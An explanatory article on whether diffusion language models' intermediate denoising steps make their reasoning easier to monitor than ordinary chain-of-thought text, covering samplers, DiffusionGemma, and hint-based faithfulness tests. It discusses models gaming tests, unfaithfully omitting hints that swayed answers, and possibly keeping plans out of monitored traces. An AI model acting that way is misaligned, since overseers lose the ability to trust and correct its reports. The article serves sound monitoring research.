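# Is reasoning in diffusion language models easier to inspect than chain-of-thought text?

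## How the two kinds of model write out reasoning

Language models are neural networks that generate text. Most in use today are autoregressive, meaning they write one small unit of text at a time, from left to right, without changing what they have already written. Diffusion language models start with a passage of placeholders or random words and refine the whole passage over repeated passes, much as image generators turn random noise into a picture. Both kinds can write out reasoning before they answer, and developers and researchers read that reasoning to find out why a model acted as it did. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) note in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that some misbehaviour, such as gaming a test instead of solving the task, is often visible only in the reasoning.

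Unlike an autoregressive model, a diffusion model also produces a series of intermediate drafts of the whole passage. A developer can save these drafts along with the probabilities used to produce them, so the model's reasoning might be easier to inspect. Whether it is depends on how each kind of model arrives at its text and which parts of that process leave a readable trace.

### Writing from left to right

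Models handle text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, an autoregressive model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A sampling rule picks one of them and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text of L tokens is the product of these single predictions:

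p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_L | all earlier tokens)

The network that makes the predictions is nearly always a transformer, in which each position can use information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. In an autoregressive model the attention is causal, meaning that each position can use information only from earlier positions. The model cannot change a token after writing it, though later tokens can contradict it.

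Chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes out in words before its answer. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent operations it can do in one pass. Writing down intermediate results lets it do more, because later passes can use those results as input. Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, review the theory and conclude that chain of thought substantially widens the class of problems a transformer can solve. The written steps are therefore part of the computation when a problem needs more steps than one pass allows, though the model may not need them for an easy problem.

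### Learning to fill in masks

The most common kind of diffusion language model learns by filling in blanks. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an early large one, LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each training text, the procedure picks a masking ratio t at random between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with a mask (a placeholder for an unknown token) independently with probability t. The model predicts the original token at every masked position at once. Its attention is bidirectional, so each prediction can use the unmasked tokens on both sides.

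Training lowers the following loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts:

L = −E [ (1/t) · Σ log p(original token at position i | damaged text) ]

The sum includes only masked positions, and E is the average over texts, ratios and random maskings. Suppose the text is "12 - 5 = 7", the ratio is 0.4, and the minus sign and the 7 are masked. The loss for this example is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of "-" and "7", multiplied by 1/0.4, or 2.5.

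The factor 1/t corrects for the number of hidden tokens. At ratio t, about tL of the L tokens are hidden, so the sum has about tL terms, and dividing by t gives every ratio the same expected weight. Each hidden token therefore counts ten times as much when a tenth of the text is hidden as when all of it is. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie et al., 2025) describes the factor as putting more emphasis on the steps close to clean text. With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the training text, so lowering the loss raises the guaranteed minimum probability that the model gives that text. Unlike older masked models such as BERT, which hid a fixed share of each text, LLaDA trains on every ratio up to fully hidden text, so it can also start generating with every token hidden.

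A second stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to answer requests. The procedure is the same except that it masks only the response.

Many later studies of diffusion reasoning rely on two research models, LLaDA and Dream. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Ye and colleagues started Dream from the trained weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model, and retrained it on 580 billion tokens, so Dream began as a model that writes left to right. The base version of Dream roughly matched Qwen2.5 on arithmetic word problems (77.2% against 78.9%). On small Sudoku puzzles, where the cells constrain one another, Dream solved 81% and Qwen2.5 solved 21%. Neither LLaDA nor Dream is a strong model by the standards of 2026. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter successor that beats both on average, and notes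 that the original LLaDA trailed good autoregressive models of its time. Findings about how LLaDA or Dream reasons may not apply to larger systems.

### Generating from a masked canvas

A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in a canvas, a fixed-length block of positions that follows the prompt and starts out fully masked. It does this over a series of denoising steps. In each step, the network predicts a probability distribution over tokens for every masked position, a rule chooses some of those positions, and the sampler commits to a token at each one, meaning that it writes the token there and later steps condition on it. Generation ends when no masks remain. Svete and Sabharwal call the part that chooses positions the "planner" and the part that fills them the "predictor". This distinction is useful because the two can fail separately and because the order of writing depends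 on the planner.

For example, suppose a model is asked how many pens are left if there are 3 boxes of 4 pens and someone gives 5 pens away. Its written working is "12 - 5 = 7", with each number and sign counted as one token. In the table, a square marks a position that is still masked.

| Step | Left to right | Diffusion, working first | Diffusion, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (empty) | □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ |
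| 1 | 12 | □ - □ = □ | □ □ □ □ 7 |
| 2 | 12 - | 12 - 5 = □ | □ - □ = 7 |
| 3 | 12 - 5 | 12 - 5 = 7 | 12 - 5 = 7 |
| 4 | 12 - 5 = | | |
| 5 | 12 - 5 = 7 | | |

All three runs end in the same text, so a reader needs the saved canvases to tell them apart. In the middle run, the model writes "12 - 5 =" before it commits "7", as it does in the autoregressive run. In the last run, it commits "7" when only the question is on the canvas, then writes the subtraction around it.

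A model may write tokens in a different order from the one in which it works them out. At step 1, the diffusion network computes predictions for all five positions together, so "12" may already have been its top prediction for the first position when the sampler chose to write the last one. An autoregressive model could also have worked out the 7 internally before writing the 12, but its output would look the same either way because it can only write the answer at the end.

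### Which positions come first

In textbook masked diffusion, the model fills positions in random order. Svete and Sabharwal prove that this severely limits reasoning. A model that must be able to fill any position at any time must sometimes produce the final answer straight from the question, as in the last column above. If it could do this perfectly on every instance, it would be solving only problems that a transformer can solve in a single pass. A planner that picks positions avoids this limit by filling in the easy parts first. It can also fill in several easy parts at once. In Svete and Sabharwal's illustration, an arithmetic expression with independent brackets takes three parallel steps, compared with eleven when written step by step.

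Practical samplers therefore choose which tokens to commit by confidence. At each step, LLaDA's sampler compares the probability of the top candidate at every masked position, commits the most probable ones and leaves the rest masked for the next step. Nie and colleagues compared the options on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with 512 positions and 256 steps. Choosing by confidence raised the base model's accuracy from 52.3% to 64.7%, but lowered the instruction-tuned model's accuracy from 72.0% to 12.9%. The drop occurred because fine-tuning had padded short answers with end-of-text tokens. The model gave these tokens such high probabilities that the sampler committed them all over the canvas, leaving little room for working out the answer.

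To fix this, they cut the canvas into blocks of 32 positions and completed the blocks from left to right, using confidence to decide the order only inside each block. Accuracy recovered to 73.8%. *Block Diffusion* (2025) builds the same compromise into the model, which is autoregressive from block to block and a diffusion model within each. The block length limits how far the writing can depart from reading order, and with blocks of one token the model writes strictly from left to right.

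Users of Dream can similarly adjust the order in which it writes, from nearly left-to-right to fully random. Other systems learn a policy for choosing which positions to fill, in some cases by reinforcement learning. So when a model writes its answer early, the sampler's settings may be part of the reason, and results from one configuration of LLaDA may not hold for others.

The number of positions filled per step also matters, because the sampler draws each token in a step independently of the others. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*. A sentence could begin "They sell" or "She sells", but a sampler that fills both positions at once may produce "She sell". *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that many users generate one token per step to avoid this, which gives up the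 speed that is diffusion's main attraction.

### Taking a token back

In standard masked diffusion, a committed token is final. LLaDA's "low-confidence remasking" discards most of the current step's new predictions but leaves tokens from earlier steps unchanged, although its name suggests revision. A sampler that has written "She sell" can't change those words later, just as an autoregressive model couldn't.

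Several newer samplers lift the restriction. Wang and colleagues give every committed token a set probability of turning back into a mask at each step. When that probability is zero, the method is the same as the ordinary sampler, so it works on an existing model without retraining. One variant is more likely to remask tokens that the model was less confident about when it wrote them. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model overwrite one token directly with another. Its sampler fills a masked position when the top candidate's probability exceeds one threshold, and replaces a written token when a different candidate's probability exceeds a second. Lowering the first threshold makes the model draft quickly and carelessly, then repair the draft. In the 100-billion-parameter model, the fast setting wrote 5.9 tokens per pass and averaged 72.3 across 33 benchmarks, while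 the cautious setting wrote 3.6 and averaged 73.5. Another option lets the model reopen blocks it has already completed.

According to *CoDR* (October 2026), samplers still usually keep committed tokens fixed instead of revising them. Its own method detects written tokens that the model supports less as the surrounding text fills in, and masks them again. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (November 2026) trains the model to identify which tokens to revise, because the ability to revise does not reliably improve the text on its own.

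When a sampler revises its output, the finished text shows less of how it was produced. If the sampler first writes "12 - 5 = 8" and then changes the 8 to a 7, the 8 remains only in the denoising record, which consists of the saved canvases and token probabilities from every step.

### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma in June 2026, with weights that anyone can download. In the release announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, Flennerhag called the model experimental and said the company's autoregressive Gemma 4 models remained the standard for high-quality output. DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active at a time, and it can write out a chain of thought before it responds. Its developers made it by retraining a Gemma 4 model, which gives researchers a rare chance to compare a diffusion model with an autoregressive one of the same size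 and origin.

DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens rather than masks, according to its developers' *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) and Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*. Each of the 256 positions on its canvas begins with a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000. The noise used in training also consists of random tokens, and the loss covers all 256 positions because the model has no marker showing which ones are noise. Some papers, including *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026), instead describe DiffusionGemma as a masked model.

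Each denoising step runs as follows.

1. The network takes in the prompt and the current canvas, with bidirectional attention across the canvas, and computes a score, or logit, for every vocabulary token at every position.
2. The sampler divides the logits by a temperature and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one at each position. The temperature starts at 0.8 and falls towards 0.4, which sharpens the probabilities as the steps go on.
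3. It draws one candidate token for each position, independently of the others.
4. It ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when all the probability sits on one token, and accepts candidates from the most certain upwards until it has used up a fixed budget.
5. It puts a new random token into every position that it did not accept.

The budget in step 4 makes this an entropy-bounded sampler. It accepts the largest set of positions whose entropies, excluding the highest, add up to no more than 0.1. Suppose five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.4 and 1.2. The first three add up to 0.09, so the sampler accepts those and the position at 0.4, and randomizes the last. It always accepts at least one position, and can accept dozens in one step when entropy is low across most of the canvas. Bounding the total reduces the "She sell" problem, because tokens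 with very low individual entropies are unlikely to conflict with one another.

The sampler chooses which positions to accept anew at every step, so a token accepted at step 4 can be replaced by a random one at step 5. Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 such reversals in 600 generations, a mean of about 7.5 per generation, though the median was 2 and 220 generations had none. The process runs for at most 48 steps and takes about 12 on average. It stops early if the average entropy over the canvas drops to 0.005 and the most likely token at every position is the same as one step earlier. The finished text consists of the most likely token at each position in the last step, even if the sampler last wrote a different token there.

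The canvas is not the only thing that passes from one step to the next. At each step the model also computes

S = softmax(logits) × W

where the logits are those already divided by the temperature and W is the embedding matrix, which holds for each vocabulary token the vector that represents it inside the network. S has one row per position, the self-conditioning vector, and each row is an average of token vectors weighted by their current probabilities. If the model gives the last place in the pens example a 60% chance of "7" and a 40% chance of "8", the canvas can show only one token there. The vector carries 0.6 times the vector for "7" plus 0.4 times the vector for "8". A small additional network transforms these rows, and the model adds the result to its representation of the canvas at the start of the next step. At the first step they are all zero.

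This design makes the raw canvas harder to read than a masked one. A mask marks a position as undecided, but a digit on DiffusionGemma's canvas could be either a tentative answer or noise. Also, after the sampler randomizes a position, the self-conditioning vector still contains the model's blended guess for it. Recording the probabilities solves both problems, because they show which tokens the model favoured at each position, and anyone who has the embedding matrix can compute S from them exactly. However, one step yields 256 × 262,144 probabilities, or about 67 million, so a complete record of a typical canvas contains about 800 million, and a practical one has to keep only the leading candidates.

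An answer longer than 256 tokens takes more than one canvas. When a canvas is done, the model appends it to the prompt, processes it once with causal attention, and starts on a fresh canvas of random tokens. It can no longer change the earlier text. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens therefore takes four canvases, which the model writes in order. Within each canvas, it can write a conclusion before the working or replace a wrong number with the right one. If an error remains when the first canvas is done, the model can correct it only in later text, as an autoregressive model would.

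## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

*Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to make diffusion models more accurate and described their reasoning as "non-linear" and "format-free". The chain of lateral thought is the series of canvases that a model produces, from the first masked one to the finished text. The name alludes to lateral thinking, which means solving problems indirectly and creatively, and which the paper contrasts with "vertical" step-by-step thinking.

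They contrast diffusion reasoning with ordinary chain of thought in three ways. It is bidirectional, because each token can depend on text on both sides. It is format-free, because the early canvases need not contain complete or grammatical sentences. It is nonlinear, because the model can write at scattered positions, for instance writing the key numbers before the words around them.

Only the unfinished canvases are format-free. In one of their examples, about cars in a traffic jam, a line of the canvas about a third of the way through contained "Subtract", "number", "cars" and "took an exit", with masks in between. The finished line was "Subtract the number of cars that took an exit." The model in this example is a version of LLaDA, which never changes a committed token, so each canvas is the finished text with some tokens still masked. The canvases therefore show the order in which the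 words arrived, but not the guesses that the model considered and dropped. To find those, a reader also needs the saved probabilities.

### A reward for the final answer only

Huang and colleagues train the model with reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts, a rule scores them, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The researchers treat every denoising step as an action. For LLaDA, each action consists of choosing which positions to fill and which tokens to put there.

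LLaDA's usual sampler chooses positions by a fixed confidence rule. Huang and colleagues replace it with a small added network that gives each masked position i a score hᵢ. They turn the scores into choices with the Plackett-Luce model, a standard way of drawing a random ranking. It draws one position with a probability proportional to exp(hᵢ), removes it from the pool, and repeats until it has K positions. The probability of drawing positions u₁ to u_K in that order is

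P(u₁, …, u_K) = ∏ₖ [ exp(h at uₖ) / Σ exp(hⱼ) ]

where the sum covers the positions still in the pool at draw k. Suppose the canvas in the pens example reads "□ - □ = □", and exp(h) is 6 for the position of the 12, 3 for the 5 and 1 for the 7. The chance of filling in the 12 and then the 5 is 6/10 × 3/4, or 45%. The chance of starting with the 7 is 10%. Because every order has a probability, training can raise or lower it. Multiplying by the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole action.

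The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The model makes 16 complete runs for each question, and each run's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 12 of the 16 runs are correct, each correct run scores about 0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. Training raises the probability of every action in the correct runs and lowers it in the wrong ones. All the steps in a run share the same score, whether or not they contributed to the answer.

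This reward does not depend on whether the intermediate steps make sense or a person can follow them. A run that commits "7" first and fills in the subtraction afterwards gets the same reward as a run that works the answer out. An earlier method, *Diffusion of Thoughts* (2024), also spread reasoning over the denoising steps. Huang and colleagues class it as vertical thinking because it learns from worked solutions that people or other models have broken into steps.

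### What the results measure

The training raised LLaDA's accuracy from 78.3% to 88.1% on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, and from 38.9% to 44.6% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. On two sets of programming tasks, accuracy rose from 40.2% to 51.6% and from 39.6% to 59.1%. Huang and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from the order of writing. In a shorter run with 64 denoising steps, they froze LLaDA and trained only the network that picks positions, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 47.3% to 69.2%. Training both parts raised it to 81.1%.

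So the order in which a diffusion model writes can greatly affect accuracy. However, the model produced the main results by writing in left-to-right blocks of only eight positions, one token per step, so those results don't depend on writing freely across the canvas. When Huang and colleagues removed the blocks and let the model write anywhere on a 256-position canvas, accuracy was almost the same (82.3%, against 83.2% with blocks of eight, both with 64 steps).

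None of these experiments tests whether anyone can understand the reasoning better. The appendices come closer, because they include recordings of the denoising process. In one, a small diffusion model fills in 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. After the reinforcement learning, it tends to fill in the cells that follow directly from the given numbers before the ones that need more working out, a pattern almost absent before that training. In another, LLaDA's top guess for one digit changes from 3 to 0 before the sampler commits it. These recordings show a researcher things that the finished text leaves out. But nobody was asked to use them to predict or explain what a model did, and nobody compared them with reading an autoregressive model's chain of thought.

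In discussing their work's broader impacts, Huang and colleagues suggest that non-linear, format-free reasoning could help in areas such as autonomous agents by "providing transparent thinking processes", which might reduce the risk of hallucination (confident false output). They don't test this.

### Who claims greater transparency

In the abstract of *LaDiR*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that their method improves interpretability over existing autoregressive, diffusion-based and latent reasoning methods. Latent reasoning means reasoning in vectors instead of words. LaDiR compresses each sentence of reasoning into a few vectors, then learns to produce such vectors by refining random noise. LLaDA and DiffusionGemma instead fill in a canvas of tokens, so findings about LaDiR may not carry over to them.

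At any stage, a separate decoder can translate LaDiR's vectors into text, which is much easier to read than the raw vectors. In a number puzzle with the target 81, an early stage decodes to "43+8=51, 54-24=30, 51+30=81", which has the right structure but uses numbers that the puzzle didn't supply. Later stages correct the parts one by one until the text reads "43+9=52, 54-25=29, 52+29=81".

The case that LaDiR's reasoning is easier to inspect than chain of thought is weaker. The evidence is a set of decoded examples, with no measure of how well readers understand them. An autoregressive model's chain of thought is already in words. An appendix makes the narrower claim that LaDiR is more interpretable than standard diffusion methods. Also, when LaDiR solves ordinary maths problems, it produces the answer from the vectors, not the decoded sentences. The decoder can reproduce a sentence almost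 perfectly from the vectors that encode it, but vectors the model generates itself could still carry information that the decoded sentences omit.

Other papers on diffusion models use similar language to make different claims. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present a diffusion model whose outputs a user can trace to parts of the prompt, human-readable concepts and training data. Diffusion training helps with tracing outputs to the prompt. Because the model has learned to handle masks, a researcher can mask part of the prompt and measure the effect without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. But most of the interpretability comes from an added layer of concepts, which they also built into autoregressive models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Top 10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Diffusion Language Model*,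 argue that non-linear reasoning would make models more capable by letting them revise their hypotheses and correct themselves.

Engels and colleagues, who audited DiffusionGemma in June 2026, make the most direct proposal for testing the idea. They suggest giving a monitor (a person or program that reads a model's output to look for misbehaviour or other specified properties) the leading candidate tokens from the intermediate steps, which they say might make diffusion models more monitorable than similar autoregressive ones. They also expect post-hoc rationalization, meaning reasoning written to fit an answer the model has already reached, to be easier to study in diffusion models. If a model reaches an answer in one step and then takes many more steps to write a justification, it probably reached the answer by some shallower route. They list both ideas as open problems. Their own monitors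 read only the finished text, and did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4.

The broad claim that diffusion reasoning is easier to inspect is mostly inferred from the fact that developers can record the denoising steps. This inference is uncertain because the extra information helps only if a monitor can use it.

### Finished text and denoising record

The claim can mean that a diffusion model's finished text reveals more than an autoregressive model's chain of thought, or that its denoising record does. These two claims need different evidence and differ in practical value. Anyone who receives a model's reasoning can read the finished text, but only someone who runs the model, or whose provider shares the data, can read the denoising record.

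Diffusion starts at a disadvantage if we inspect only the finished text because, as the pens example showed, the layout doesn't reveal whether the model wrote the working before the answer. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) gives an example in which the answer appears at the end of the response but was the seventh token the model committed. A model can also work out an answer before writing it, even when the answer appears first in the text. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that masked diffusion models keep their accuracy when the prompt tells them to put the answer first, while autoregressive models get much worse.

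The finished text would need some other advantage to make up for this. A diffusion model with a revising sampler might be able to go back and repair a wrong step, so that its working and its answer agree more often. That would make the text more consistent, but it wouldn't show that the working produced the answer. These repairs could even remove useful evidence, since a reader can sometimes use an uncorrected mistake to find where the reasoning went wrong.

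The record is more promising because it includes the finished text and can also contain steps that the finished text lacks. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence, but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it, so the 3 didn't appear in the finished text.

Autoregressive models also leave a record, because a developer can save the probabilities behind each token. A passage of 256 tokens gives 256 sets of probabilities, while a typical DiffusionGemma canvas of the same length gives about 3,000. More importantly, the diffusion model predicts the same position repeatedly, so a reader who knows where the answer will go can see which answer the model favoured at each stage. To learn the same about an autoregressive model, a researcher has to interrupt its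 reasoning and ask for an answer.

### What "easier to inspect" could mean

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text, whether or not it reflects what the model did. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to score legibility from 0 (unintelligible, or in a different language from the question) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). They separately score coverage, or whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. When they scrambled the text into a code, legibility fell sharply. When they deleted an important step, coverage fell but the rest often remained legible.

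They then scored five autoregressive models on hard questions that the models had answered correctly. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. On tasks like these, finished diffusion text has almost no room to be more legible than ordinary chain of thought, so any advantage must come from something else.

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what caused the answer. Emmons and colleagues point out that researchers can't measure it directly, because that would require knowing how the model really reasoned. They can only test it indirectly, for example by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

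Monitorability is how well an observer can predict specified properties of a model's behaviour from its trace, meaning whatever record of the run the observer receives. It depends on the observer as well as the trace. A program might decode a trace that no person can read, so Emmons and colleagues treat their scores, which concern human readers, as a lower bound on monitorability in general.

The pens question shows how a trace can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a model takes the answer from a nearly identical training problem and then writes "12 - 5 = 7". The text is legible and covers the subtraction, but it is unfaithful because the subtraction played no part in producing the answer. Suppose instead that the prompt includes a note saying the teacher thinks the answer is 8, and the model writes "12 - 5 = 8". This is also unfaithful, since it doesn't mention the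 note. But a monitor that has seen the prompt and can subtract will infer that the note probably influenced the answer, so the trace is monitorable in that respect. If the model writes necessary working in a private shorthand, the trace may be faithful but illegible, and only a monitor that has learned the shorthand can use it.

Engels and colleagues add two terms that matter for the denoising record. Variable transparency is whether a person can understand single snapshots of the computation. Algorithmic transparency is whether they can use those snapshots to reconstruct the process that produced the output. One of their examples suggests that a model can have the first without the second. They asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 4, its leading guess was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled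 in its reasoning, including the square roots of the two limits, and changed the answer to 8, which is correct.

Anyone can read those snapshots, and the order of events suggests that the written reasoning led the model to correct its answer from 9 to 8. But the model might have worked out the 8 internally while it was writing the reasoning, since every position on the canvas can influence every other at each step and the model does a good deal of internal computation between canvases. Confirming that the written reasoning led to the correction would take an experiment, such as blocking the reasoning and checking whether the 9 stays.

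### What a fair test needs

A direct test would give monitors traces from both kinds of model and ask them to predict something researchers can check independently, such as whether a hint in the prompt changed the answer. The test should keep everything else as similar as possible, so that researchers can attribute any difference in the monitors' accuracy to diffusion itself.

The models being compared should have the same origin. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 do, but the retraining may have changed DiffusionGemma's abilities as well as how it writes. Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers, because a model's reasoning can be confused simply because the question is too hard for it. A comparison of two models could likewise use only the questions that both answer correctly. If the aim is to detect misbehaviour, both models also have to misbehave often enough. Engels and colleagues left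 out five sets of tasks because at least one model barely reacted to the change in the prompt, and a sixth because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

The tasks should be hard enough that the model needs to write out its reasoning. On an easy task, the text may be a post-hoc rationalization for either kind of model. But a hard task may take DiffusionGemma several canvases, which it writes in order, so the test would partly measure ordinary left-to-right reasoning. Ideally, the tasks would need substantial reasoning that fits within one 256-token canvas. Engels and colleagues list this as a gap in their work and note that future models may have larger canvases.

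The traces should be of similar length. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 in all of the monitoring evaluations, and longer chains are generally easier to monitor. Neither model lets developers set the length, but researchers could compare pairs of traces that happen to be about equally long, or adjust for length in the analysis.

The monitors should have the same budget. Listing just the top token for each position at each of 12 steps takes about 3,000 tokens per canvas, compared with 256 for the finished text. If a monitor does better with the record, the extra input and computation could be the reason. The monitor for the autoregressive model should therefore get a similar amount of material, such as the saved token probabilities or several more runs on the same question. Both monitors also need practice with their material. Language models are trained on a great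 deal of ordinary prose and very few denoising records, so a poor result with the record could reflect that lack of training.

Giving some monitors the denoising steps in shuffled order would also help. If they do as well as monitors that see the steps in the original order, the benefit comes from the extra tokens and not from seeing how the reasoning developed. The table shows how the main comparisons would bear on the claim.

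| Result when the other conditions match | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Monitors do better with finished diffusion text than with autoregressive text | The finished text is more revealing |
| Monitors do better with the denoising record than with autoregressive text plus its probabilities | The record is more revealing |
| The record improves on finished diffusion text, but only to the level of autoregressive text | Recording the steps makes up for a loss, with no net advantage |
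| The record adds nothing to finished diffusion text | The extra information is redundant, or these monitors can't use it |
| Monitors do worse with the record than with autoregressive text | Ordinary chain of thought is easier to inspect |

Good predictions would establish monitorability on the tasks tested, but not faithfulness. A monitor might notice that the model usually takes longer to settle on an answer when the prompt contains a hint, without knowing how the model used the hint. To test whether the record shows the real causes, researchers would need to change an intermediate guess and let the model continue. If a 3 on the canvas appears from the record to have determined the next number, replacing it with a 4 should change that number.

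Researchers would also need to test models that have a reason to hide something. Emmons and colleagues say their scores describe how readable reasoning is by default and can't replace tests against models that try to evade a monitor. Likewise, a monitor that reads a denoising record well when the model isn't trying to evade it may miss a plan that the model has learned to keep out of its leading guesses.

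## What tests of chain-of-thought text show about its limits

A record of a diffusion model's intermediate steps helps with inspection only if it contains something that ordinary chain of thought leaves out. Researchers have tested for such omissions since 2023, mostly in autoregressive models. They planted clues in questions to see whether the reasoning mentioned them, and cut or altered the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the chance to monitor written reasoning "new and fragile".

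### Hint tests

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a clue that points to a particular answer, such as the teacher's note in the pens example, which gives the answer as 8. If the model switches to the clue's answer, the clue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the clue. They usually choose clues that point to a wrong answer, because a model that gives the right answer may have worked it out without the clue.

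Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 and found that models rarely mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They reported that one of these models, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged hints only 39% of the time.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) ran a larger version of this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Young paired each of 498 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU and GPQA datasets with six kinds of misleading hint: a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern, a tag in the question's metadata, details of an automatic grader, and leaked information. In about 30% of roughly 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that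 the hint pointed to.

These models write their reasoning in one block of text and their answer in another. Young searched each block for words associated with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where the hint words appeared | Share of the 10,506 misled responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A monitor that read only the answers would have missed most mentions of the hints, though the gap between reasoning and answers varied greatly by model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used hint words in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its 819 answers, while DeepSeek-R1 usually repeated them in the answer. Only 2.4% of the responses that followed the professor's hint left it out of both the reasoning and the answer, compared with about 17% of those that followed a supposed earlier answer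 or leaked information.

The word search is a crude measure. It misses paraphrases, as Young points out, and it can count words unrelated to the hint, since "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" are on the list and also appear in ordinary reasoning about exam questions. So the table gives good evidence that the reasoning reveals more than the answer does, but weaker evidence about how often a model acknowledges what influenced it.

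### How the score depends on the scorer

In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much the scoring method matters. The data were 10,276 cases from the same 12 models, each one a case where the model had switched from its original answer to the wrong answer in the hint. Young scored all of them in three ways:

- A search for 38 patterns of wording, such as "the professor suggested", counted 74.4% of the cases as faithful.
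- The same search, followed by a vote among three language models on the cases without a match, counted 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, a language model that Young used to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

For DeepSeek-R1, the three scoring methods gave 91.6%, 94.8% and 74.8%, all far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Chen's team used different prompts and another version of the model, so the scoring method may explain only part of the gap.

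The methods differed mainly in what they counted as acknowledging a hint. Suppose a model writes "The professor suggested B, but I should check", and then gives a faulty argument for B. The word search finds a match and counts the case as faithful, but a judge looking for signs that the model relied on the professor may not. Young's results by type of hint fit this explanation.

| Hint | Word search plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
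|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Leaked information | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader details | 80.6% | 77.7% |

On the professor hints, the two methods agreed in 56.5% of cases, which is barely better than chance. One said yes 97.3% of the time and the other 53.9%, so they would have agreed in about 53.7% of cases even if their verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

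κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Sonnet rejected 883 of the professor cases that the other method had accepted, and accepted only 2 that the other method had rejected.

The choice of method changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by word search plus vote but seventh by Sonnet's judgement, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Some models word their acknowledgements in ways that a fixed list of patterns misses. Adding the vote raised Nemotron-Nano-9B's score from 37.5% to 67.4%, but raised Qwen3.5-27B's only from 97.5% to 98.9%.

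Young doesn't argue that any of the methods is correct, and which is more useful depends on the purpose. A monitor looking for hints may need only a mention, because that shows a reader where to look. Someone who wants to know why the model chose B needs evidence that it relied on the hint. Even then, Sonnet judges from the text and can't observe the cause.

This makes it risky to compare a diffusion model's faithfulness score from one paper with an autoregressive model's score from another. A difference of ten points could come entirely from the scoring method. Researchers would need to score both models with the same method, and preferably with several, because a list of phrases compiled from autoregressive text could miss a diffusion model's wording.

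### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting errors

A hint test concerns only one planted cause, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the written reasoning contributed to the answer. Researchers test that by altering the reasoning itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. According to Young's summary of the results, models could still reach correct answers after such changes, which suggests that some of the reasoning was post-hoc rationalization.

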